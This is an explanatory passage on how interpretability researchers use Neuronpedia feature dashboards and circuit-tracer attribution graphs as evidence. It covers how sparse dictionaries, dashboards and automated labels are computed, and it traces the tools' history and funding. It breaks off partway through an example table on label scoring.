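# Neuronpedia, feature dashboards and open attribution graphs as evidence in interpretability research

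## What claims are feature dashboards and attribution graphs used to support?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers in the field try to work out what the numbers inside a trained language model mean, and they share much of what they find through two kinds of display. A feature dashboard is a web page about one internal element of a model, consisting mostly of passages of text on which that element is active. An attribution graph is a diagram of the way many such elements combined to produce one token of output. The website Neuronpedia hosts both, and the open-source library circuit-tracer generates the graphs. To judge what either display can support, readers need to know what these elements are, which requires knowing a little about how language models work.

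### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" as an example. A grammatical continuation has a plural verb, "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys" and not the nearer noun "cabinet". To predict the right verb, something inside the model has to keep track of the subject.

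The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so after three layers the vector at a given position is

vector = token embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + (attention₃ + MLP₃)

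if one ignores some rescaling along the way. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, the additive form is what makes the architecture convenient to analyse: one can split the state of the model into contributions from individual components. It also means that a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 20, since its contribution stays in the sum.

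Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of information from them. In the example, information about "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb, only through attention. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. The numbers in this longer list are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, which are raw scores for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

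### From neurons to features

Interpreting neurons one by one often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength *t*, a reading along its own direction gives *t* and a reading along either of the others gives −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero makes the recovery exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel, and the state is identical to one with no active features. So the scheme works well only when features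 are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues give an example with two neurons and two perpendicular feature directions, where rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the practical lesson is to look for directions in activation space rather than expect each concept to have its own neuron.

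Sparse dictionaries are the standard tool for finding such directions. A sparse dictionary is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. In the form that Hanna and colleagues give, it has two steps:

z = f(E h + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = D z + c  (decoder)

Here h is the input activation vector, E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and f is a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of D is the direction that feature contributes to the rebuilt vector ĥ. z is much longer than h, often 32 times as long or more, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any given input.

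Suppose h = (2, 3, 4, 0.3), the dictionary has six features, and the offsets are zero. The encoder holds one row of weights per feature. Feature 4 has the row (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), so it scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Feature 2 has the row (0, 1, −1, 0), so it scores 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Let feature 1 come out at 2 and the remaining three at 0. Then z = (2, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0), with two active features. If their decoder directions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), the rebuilt vector is

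2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 3, 4, 0).

The 0.3 in the last place is missing. This leftover is the reconstruction error, and real dictionaries always have some.

The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features, but has no term for meaning. Features often line up with human concepts, but this is an empirical finding that researchers have to check feature by feature. The size of an activation also has no absolute scale. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that one can multiply a feature's decoder direction by any positive number and divide its activation by the same number without changing the rebuilt vector, so a 5 in one dictionary need not be comparable to a 5 in another.

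Dictionaries are named for what they rebuild. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the same vector it receives. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have a separate dictionary for each layer, and each feature contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3 is therefore a sum over features from layers 1, 2 and 3, with a separate decoder matrix for each pair of layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the current kind of attribution graph, uses CLTs because they make the graphs much simpler. Hanna and colleagues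 describe CLTs as harder to train than PLTs, and their library accepts both.

### The two displays

A feature dashboard is a page about one such feature. Its maker runs a large body of text through the model, records how active the feature is on each token, and displays the passages where it was most active. The page also shows the output tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most, along with some summary statistics. A person or another language model then writes a short label. Hanna and colleagues show such a display for an SAE feature that is active at similar places in all its top passages, and they conclude that it "appears to fire on the ends of plural noun subjects".

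An attribution graph covers one prompt and usually one predicted token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active on that prompt, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs, and each weighted arrow shows the direct effect of one node on another. The full graph is too large to read, so software prunes it and an analyst gathers similar nodes into labelled groups. For "The keys on the cabinet", the finished graph is a small diagram that runs from the words at the bottom, through a few labelled groups of features, to the predicted verb. Every feature in the diagram gets its label from a dashboard, so any flaws in those dashboards carry over to the graph.

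### Four claims

People use these displays to support at least four different claims, each of which asks more of the evidence than the one before:

1. This feature fires on X.
2. This feature represents X.
3. The model uses this feature for Y.
4. These features together produced output Z.

The claim that the plural feature "fires on" plural subjects is a claim about correlation. Supporting it requires a record, across many texts, of how often the feature is active on plural subjects, how often it is inactive on them, and how often it is active on something else. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They rate it as moderate if the label predicts, on unseen texts, both where the feature should be active and where it should not.

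Saying that a feature "represents" X adds the claim that it tracks X itself rather than something that usually accompanies X. Most English plurals end in "s", so a feature that fires on plural subjects may be tracking the letter. Testing it on "children" and "glass" would distinguish the two readings. Lamsiyah and colleagues require hard cases like these for their strongest grade, along with evidence that the label doesn't fit neighbouring features equally well. The claim also rests on assumptions that authors seldom state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several, including that a feature doesn't break down into simpler ones and that it stands for a single coherent concept. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to say "represents". Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a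 feature, so on their usage, showing that a feature represents X requires changing its activation and observing a change in behaviour. Many dashboards carry confident labels without any such test.

Saying that a model "uses" a feature is a causal claim, which observation alone cannot establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which evidence about association does not justify claims about intervention. In the paper's example, activity at some layer may predict very well whether a model will refuse a request, even though an earlier layer may be driving both the activity and the refusal. Finding out whether a model uses a plural feature to choose a verb form requires an intervention, such as setting the feature to zero or raising it on a singular subject, to see whether the verb changes.

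Even then, the intervention has to be compared with the right control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models draw on a planted hint when they generate explanations for their answers. The hint, a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, raised the rate of picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In the most promising case, a direction recovered the identity of the hint almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and edits along it moved the output more than edits along a random direction did. Many papers would count that as a positive result. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the hint. This is one preprint on fairly small models, and the directions were not SAE features, but the same concern applies to any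 intervention that lacks a matched control.

The fourth claim is about a mechanism, and a successful intervention can be misleading evidence for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a toy model, based on an earlier argument by Makelov and others. The model's state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Its output is the second number plus the third, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The difference in output comes entirely from the third number. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is zero on both inputs. If a researcher picks the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copies A's value along it into the run on B, the state becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as it would if this direction carried the answer. But the edit changed the output through the second number, which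 the model does not use to distinguish A from B.

A claim that several features together produced an output needs evidence about the links as well as the endpoints. If a graph has an arrow from the plural feature to a "say a plural verb" feature, then suppressing the first should weaken the second by roughly the predicted amount in the original model. Researchers also have to consider other routes to the same output. A redundant route can hide a real mechanism, since the model may keep producing "are" after the feature that normally supports it is gone. Ameisen and colleagues write that a graph's nodes "suggest" which features matter and its edges "suggest" how, and they test those suggestions by perturbing features in the underlying model.

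Later claims among the four do not always imply the earlier ones. A feature can have a real causal effect on the verb while its label is wrong, which would make the third claim true and the second false. Shi and colleagues divide similar claims into six levels, from statistical presence alone to an account that predicts new counterfactuals, and they also do not treat each level as implying the ones below it. Still, later claims generally take more work to support.

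### A shared format for evidence

Dashboards and attribution graphs have started to serve as a shared format for evidence in interpretability, a standard display that researchers accept as support for a claim without redoing the analysis. Similarly, a cardiologist can read an electrocardiogram from another hospital without repeating the recording, because the electrode positions and scales are standard. The layout of dashboards and attribution graphs varies little from one paper to the next, and in the circuit-tracer interface a URL holds the whole annotated circuit, so researchers can share a finding as a link.

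Doctors could check what a heart trace meant against other evidence about the same heart, but there is no agreed list of the features in a real language model to check a dashboard against. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that only synthetic settings, where the researcher planted the features, allow a direct comparison. The format is also the same whichever claim it accompanies. An author can link one dashboard after the sentence "this feature fires on plural subjects" and again after "the model uses this feature to choose the verb", and a reader who clicks will find the same passages both times.

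## How did Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer become shared tools?

Researchers were attaching links to claims about neural networks some years before anyone made a dashboard for a sparse autoencoder. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine image-recognition models (the announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ (2020), the site offered generated images that show what the network responds to, real images that make a neuron fire strongly, and plots of the neuron's response to families of artificial images.

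OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a researcher who speculates that unit 447 in one layer of the vision model InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds this car detector from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer below. With a page for each neuron, colleagues could look at all three in seconds rather than minutes, and they wouldn't have to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher meant. The pictures on those pages are evidence about whether the units detect wheels, windows and cars, but much weaker evidence about whether the car detector uses the other two.

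Language models soon had similar pages. Neel Nanda built Neuroscope, which shows the 20 passages that most activate each neuron in a range of language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI in May 2023, used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI released the explanations with tools for viewing them. It said that the vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or higher.

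Researchers then shifted their focus from neurons to features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer model. One of the model's polysemantic neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders produced dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Alongside the paper, the team published browsable pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries, and later dashboards copy their layout. Shan Carter and Chris Olah worked on both Microscope and the Anthropic paper.

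### From a game to a database of features

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site started as a reference for the neurons of GPT2-Small, with data from Neuroscope and data and code from OpenAI's neuron project. William Saunders, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, gave informal advice.

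Neuronpedia soon became a game. Players looked at the passages that activated a neuron and typed an explanation, which a language model scored. The game had pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop. Lin hoped to use the explanations to fine-tune models that would explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and he reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

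That result is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4's explanations were mostly poor by OpenAI's own account and the scoring method often failed to account for context. For a neuron that fires on "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat", the label "the word 'cat'" could outscore the more accurate "cat with a colour before it". Scoring also cost about 24 cents per explanation, which Lin paid himself at first, so he had to cap how many each player could submit in a day. Several researchers who tried the game told him that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain, because so many are polysemantic.

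In early 2024 Lin shut the game down. He said it served only one part of one research question, and he wanted a site that more researchers could use. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT2-Small, set the new direction. The relaunched site hosted Bloom's SAEs, with roughly 300,000 features, and in March 2024 it gained an API that lets other programs query it. Visitors could also type in their own sentence and see whether a feature fired on it, which the developers considered crucial because a feature's top passages can be misleading.

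Two open-source libraries brought Anthropic's dashboard design to the new site. Callum McDougall wrote the first, sae_vis, and announced it on 31 March 2024 in *SAE-VIS* (McDougall, 2024) as a tool for making dashboards like those in Anthropic's research. Neuronpedia was already using it by then. sae_vis has a feature-centred view and a prompt-centred view, which lists the features that score highest on text the user supplies.

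Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, adapted McDougall's code into the second library, *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024). It produces dashboards in bulk and works with any SAE in SAELens, Decode's library for training and using SAEs. One mode writes its output in the format Neuronpedia needs, and a later addition handles cross-layer transcoders, one layer at a time. Dashboards from different research groups look so alike because they are built on the same code. The layout is fixed, but whoever runs the library chooses the text corpus and how many prompts to draw from it, so two pages that look identical can rest on very different samples of text.

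### Opening the code

Until 2025 anyone could use Neuronpedia, but only its own small team could build new features. Each research collaboration added something to the site, so each had to wait for the team's engineers. Lin gives this as a main reason for releasing the code on 31 March 2025. The team had spent the two months before the release cleaning up the existing code, with most new features on hold.

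The code and data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them. A research group can now run a private copy of the site with its own model and SAEs, replace one part, such as the server that runs the models, or propose changes to the public site. The data came to more than four terabytes at the time and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features (which Neuronpedia also calls latents), over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. A paper that cites a Neuronpedia page depends on that page staying online, but the data release at least lets other people keep a copy of the data.

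The biggest risk, Lin wrote, was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or structured to use. By April 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 98 forks, or copies made by other developers under their own accounts. It's hard to know how many of those are working sites.

### The release of 29 May 2025

At first, outsiders could only look at attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had published graphs of Anthropic's own models earlier in 2025, but the weights of those models are not public, so a reader who doubted a graph could not generate another one for a slightly different prompt.

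Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) changed this on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, lead authors on the original paper, mentored them. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, where users can explore the graphs in a browser. Lin led that work, with Curt Tigges as Decode's science lead.

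The first worked examples used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which are small models with about two billion and one billion parameters. For Gemma, the developers could reuse transcoders from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had already trained and released. Anthropic listed three things that researchers could now do:

- trace circuits in the supported models by generating their own graphs
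- view, annotate and share graphs in the browser
- change the values of features and see how the model's output changes

The release also came with a notebook of examples covering multi-step reasoning and how the models represent different languages. It included some graphs that Anthropic had not analysed and invited others to study.

On the website, a user types a prompt, clicks a button and gets a graph a few seconds later. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) reported on 13 June, about two weeks after the release, that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. This suggests that the interface had removed most of the effort of generating a graph, though the count doesn't show how many graphs anyone went on to study.

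At that point, users could generate graphs on demand only for Gemma-2-2B. Researchers using another model or method could upload graphs they had made elsewhere. Neuronpedia published a schema that specifies the fields a graph file must contain, along with a validator that flags errors. Both follow Anthropic's original data formats. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, uploaded a graph of GPT2-Small, and the research group EleutherAI uploaded one of a four-layer model called Gelu-4L.

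The file format is therefore used more widely than the method. Neuronpedia offers the same functions for an uploaded graph as for one it generated itself, whatever code produced it. This makes graphs easier to compare, but a graph that looks familiar may not have been made with circuit-tracer's procedure. Lin said that the public menus featured examples from the circuit-tracer repository and Anthropic's paper by default, and that other researchers could ask to have theirs added.

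Attribution graphs have little room for text beside each node, and the existing automated explanations were wordy, so Neuronpedia introduced a method that produces much shorter labels. This method became the default for features in layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the later part of the model.

One of Anthropic's three uses, testing a graph by changing its features, came to the graph page later than the others. In the first weeks, users could make a graph in the browser without writing code, but to test it they needed the library or Neuronpedia's separate steering tool. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced interventions on features in the graph interface on 6 August, about ten weeks after the release. Lin demonstrated them with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma completes with "Austin". Suppressing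 a group of features labelled "Texas" changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York. Lin called such results "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed circuit, though not proof.

### More models and a second viewer

The same August post introduced *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. For one part of the report, four teams split the work of building, training and comparing eleven types of transcoder, which would have been slow for any of them alone.

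The collaboration also produced software for others to use. Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer added support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the kind used in Anthropic's original paper, and pretrained CLTs became available for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. EleutherAI released clt-training, a library for training CLTs on modest hardware. Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Lin thought it would be interesting to compare that written reasoning with the internal steps in a graph. This was difficult in the first version, which limited prompts to 64 tokens and did not yet allow interventions on the model.

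Dashboards reached larger models sooner than graphs did. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced dashboards for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, the largest model on Neuronpedia until then, using an SAE Goodfire had trained. A dashboard needs only one dictionary, at one place in the model, while a graph needs someone to pay for training transcoders at every layer.

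Google DeepMind produced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across ten of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) described the collection in January 2026, and Neuronpedia began to host dashboards for its features. The same post covered version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer, which can generate graphs for any model in Transformers, a widely used library of open models, once the user writes a short mapping that gives the names of the model's parts. Generating graphs still requires suitable transcoders, so in practice the limit is now the supply of trained dictionaries rather than the software. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a form of circuit tracing that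 includes attention, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) call Neuronpedia's interfaces "very useful" but find them hard to extend and to fit into their own research. Their library trains CLTs, labels the features and displays the graphs in a simpler viewer that academic groups can modify. As a demonstration, they trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. They believe theirs is the first open-source code to train CLTs for a model of that size. That claim is open to some question, because CLTs for the same model had been public since August 2025 and EleutherAI had a training library, which they cite.

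CLT-Forge replaces Neuronpedia's viewer but still uses circuit-tracer. Draye and colleagues convert their CLTs into a format that circuit-tracer accepts, then use that library to compute and prune graphs and to run interventions. An error in circuit-tracer would therefore appear in both viewers, so agreement between them is not an independent check on a graph.

Neuronpedia has since rebuilt the software behind its displays. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a program that runs the models and records their activations for all of the site's main tools, including circuit tracing and steering. Researchers can read or change activations at 34 standard places in a model, called hook points, which have the same names for every architecture. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of the ordinary Transformers library on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

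When dashboards are used as evidence, the engine's accuracy checks matter more than its speed. Lin's team compared the engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models, and says it found several incorrect outputs in the other engines. Dashboard numbers can thus be wrong for mundane reasons unrelated to sparse autoencoders. The comparison scripts are public, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

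### Size, funding and control

As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page lists 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and more than five terabytes of data. It offers search over 50 million features and other vectors. The search presumably covers only part of the collection, because the site already had over 60 million features in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 alone has over 64 million. The opening page of the documentation, *Introduction*, also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, and the site now has viewers for attention heads, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

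The list excludes models with private weights, including most leading commercial systems. Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are on the site, but visitors cannot generate new ones for that model.

Decode Research maintains both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Its donation page lists it as a project hosted by another organisation, Ashgro Inc. The money has come largely from funders of AI safety work. Lin paid the early bills himself, then had a short grant. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks, gave a year of support. Neuronpedia currently lists its supporters, without amounts, as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (an AI safety fund), Anthropic, the funding platform Manifund "and others". When Lin thanked important contributors in March 2025, he also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment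 team, but not Anthropic.

Anthropic helps fund Neuronpedia, which displays the company's methods. Anthropic also designed the original dashboard, developed the attribution graph, supplied the data format and mentored the developers of circuit-tracer. Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia marks as featured come from Anthropic or its Fellows. None of this shows that Anthropic decides what goes on the site, which also hosts work with unfavorable results for sparse autoencoders. For example, AxBench, from a Stanford group, reports in its title that "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

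## What does a feature dashboard show, and how is it computed?

Neuronpedia has a page for feature 6899 of a sparse autoencoder at layer 9 of GPT2-Small. The feature's label is "quantitative information such as percentages and numbers related to demographics or statistics". The page lists the ten output tokens the feature promotes most, beginning with "total", "population" and "electorate", and the ten it suppresses most. It also gives an activation density of 0.115 per cent. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, from an older version of the site's documentation, lists the other usual parts: the top activating passages, correlated neurons, and a box where readers can test the feature on their own text.

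The passages and the density depend on a text corpus, the token lists come from weights alone, and the label usually comes from a second language model.

### From a corpus to coloured passages

Computing the passages and statistics takes six steps:

1. Choose a corpus and cut it into passages of a fixed length.
2. Run each passage through the model up to the point where the dictionary takes its input, apply the encoder, and record the feature's activation on every token.
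3. Rank the tokens by activation and keep the text around the highest ones.
4. Split the lower activations into ranges and keep a few examples from each.
5. Draw a histogram of the nonzero activations, and divide their number by the total number of tokens to get the density.
6. Colour each token in the displayed passages according to the feature's activation on it.

Nearly every step has settings that someone must choose. For feature 6899, the sample was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The feature's density of 0.115 per cent means it was active on about 3,600 of those tokens.

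These settings vary across the site. For a feature of the small model Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia used 32,768 passages from the Pile, a large mixed text collection. The page for a Gemma-2-2B feature lists half as many passages, and another page uses a different corpus, SlimPajama. All three pages use 128-token passages, the closest thing to a default. Each page lists its settings in a configuration panel, which few readers probably open.

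A sample of three million tokens is large enough for a feature like 6899, but too small for a rare one. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.003 per cent for a feature that promotes the word "dashboard", or roughly 90 active tokens in the sample. The features that Bricken and colleagues studied typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. At the rare end, a sample of this size would contain about three active tokens, so the "top" passages would include every passage where the feature fired. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens for their pages and took only ten tokens from each context, so their examples came from ten million contexts, compared with 24,576 in this sample.

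Passage length limits what a feature can respond to. The SAE behind the "dashboard" feature has a context size of 1,024 tokens, but the feature's page uses 128-token passages, so it could not show a dependence on something 500 tokens earlier. The displayed excerpt may be even shorter. Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on either side of the selected token.

Dashboards also sample the lower activations in different ways. Suppose a feature is active on ten tokens, with activations of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10. Hanna and colleagues describe sorting activations into quantiles, which hold equal numbers of tokens. With five quantiles, the top one holds the 7 and the 10, and the bottom one holds two of the 1s. Bricken and colleagues instead use evenly spaced fractions of the maximum. Five equal steps from 0 to 10 would put six of the ten tokens in the lowest step and one in the highest.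 A page that shows the same number of examples from every step therefore makes strong activations look more common than they are.

Either method is better than showing only the top passages, because a feature can respond to other text when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 98 per cent of the tokens where the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25 per cent of those where the feature is barely active.

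The colour scale is also a choice. Activations have no absolute scale, so it makes sense to show each feature's maximum activation in full colour. A token at 5 per cent of that maximum then looks almost blank, and the top token of a weak feature looks as vivid as the top token of a strong one.

These panels cover only half of the claim that a feature fires on X. They show the text on which the feature was active, but not how often X occurred without the feature, because inactive tokens mostly appear only as neighbours of active ones. Bricken and colleagues had to measure this separately for an Arabic-script feature. They scored tokens for how likely they were to be Arabic script, and over 40 million tokens these scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation. In a set of random examples, the feature missed the Arabic prefix "al-" five times, and each time another Arabic-script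 feature was active instead.

### The promoted and suppressed tokens

The token lists don't require any text. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, gives the feature's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary:

w = d W_U

Here d is the decoder direction, W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token, and w holds one number per token. Bricken and colleagues use a dictionary that reconstructs MLP neuron activations rather than the residual stream, so they first multiply d by the MLP's output weights. They also include an approximation of the rescaling just before the logits.

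Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, d = (1, 2), and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose columns are (1, 1) for "are", (1, −1) for "is" and (1, 0) for "the". Then:

- "are": 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3
- "is": 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1
- "the": 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Bricken and colleagues shift the values to make the median zero. Here the median is 1, and subtracting it gives 2 for "are", −2 for "is" and 0 for "the". The dashboard would list "are" as promoted and "is" as suppressed. If the three tokens were equally likely beforehand, a feature activation of 0.5 would raise the probability of "are" from 33 to 67 per cent and lower that of "is" to 9 per cent.

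Each list on the Neuronpedia pages has ten entries, however little the feature affects the output, so the values matter as well as the tokens. The "dashboard" feature's most promoted token has a value of 2.17 and its most suppressed token has a value of −0.36, so the promoted tokens stand out. The values on the SlimPajama page only range from 0.10 to −0.07, but the promoted tokens still form an obvious group: "typical", "example", "sample", and words for "example" in Turkish and Chinese.

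The token lists are relevant to claims about what the model uses a feature for, but they are calculated from the model's weights, not measured from its outputs. Bricken and colleagues give three ways the numbers could overstate the real effect. The values could be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations. The feature could be active only where other features have already made its promoted tokens very unlikely. Or the approximation of the rescaling could be poor. They concluded from further tests that none of these was a problem in their one-layer model. In a deeper model, the calculation also leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

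Their original dashboards included one of those tests. For each displayed passage, they set the feature to zero, reran the rest of the model, and underlined tokens in blue if the feature had helped predict them and in red if it had made them harder to predict. This intervention covers only a few passages, but it is much better evidence that the model uses the feature than a list of tokens is. Neuronpedia's older documentation doesn't mention these underlines among the parts of its dashboards, so a visitor who wants causal evidence has to gather it separately, for example by steering the model with the feature.

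### What the labelling model sees

Neuronpedia's first automated explanations used OpenAI's method, under the name oai_token-act-pair. The labelling model receives the top passages with the activation on each token and writes a short description of what they have in common. OpenAI acknowledged that such a description covers only the inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label would be the same either way.

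The SlimPajama feature has this problem. GPT-4o mini, using the same method, labeled it "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", which has no obvious connection to promoting the word "example". The label could accurately describe the feature's input while the promoted word describes its output, but a reader who sees only the label would miss the effect on output.

Bricken and colleagues gave their labelling model, Claude 2, more information. They gave it 49 examples: ten from the top range, two from each of twelve lower ranges, five random ones, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. They also included the output tokens at the top and bottom of the list. The examples from other contexts matter for a feature that fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, since the top passages alone could suggest that it fires on every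 "the".

Lin introduced the np_max-act-logits method in June 2025. It gives the labelling model short lists of the tokens with the highest activation, the tokens that immediately follow them, and the output tokens that the feature promotes most. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the model receives 24 tokens of text around each maximum and the top ten output tokens. The page describes the method as an attempt to replicate the labelling in Anthropic's attribution graph paper.

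The labelling model looks for a pattern in these lists and describes it in as few words as possible. If the following tokens share a pattern, the label is "say" plus that pattern. Lin compares the new labels with those from the older method for some features of Gemma-2-2B. For one at layer 21, the older method had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. The feature's top output tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities". For another, at layer 20, the older label was "citation numbers". In every example the next token was "8", so the new label is "say 8".

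The "say 8" label sounds like a description of what the feature does, but it is based only on a correlation between the feature's activation and what came next in the corpus. Lin notes that the feature's promoted output tokens had nothing to do with the number 8. The feature might still help to produce an 8 through later layers, which the token list can't show.

Lin also expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns spread over longer passages, because it relies more on lists of tokens than on full context. He had not found an example of this when he wrote.

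The choice of labelling model also matters. Neuronpedia's page for the method shows two labels for the same layer-0 feature of Gemma-2-2B, next to a passage containing "non-consecutively". Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "con" and GPT-4.1 nano produced "science/tech". But for a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini and Claude both produced "consciousness". Labelling occasionally fails. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a page about a later method, includes a "label" that consists of several hundred words of the labelling model's working.

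Some labelling methods don't use passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one where the model under study labels its own features. Researchers prompt the model for the meaning of a placeholder token, insert the feature's activation at that position, and read the continuation.

### How to score a label

Scoring methods test whether a language model that knows only the label can predict where the feature is active. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced, the language model predicts an activation for each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Take the phrase "The keys near glass cabinets" and two candidate labels, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 9:

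| | The | keys | near | glass | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction from "words ending in s" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Prediction from "plural nouns" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

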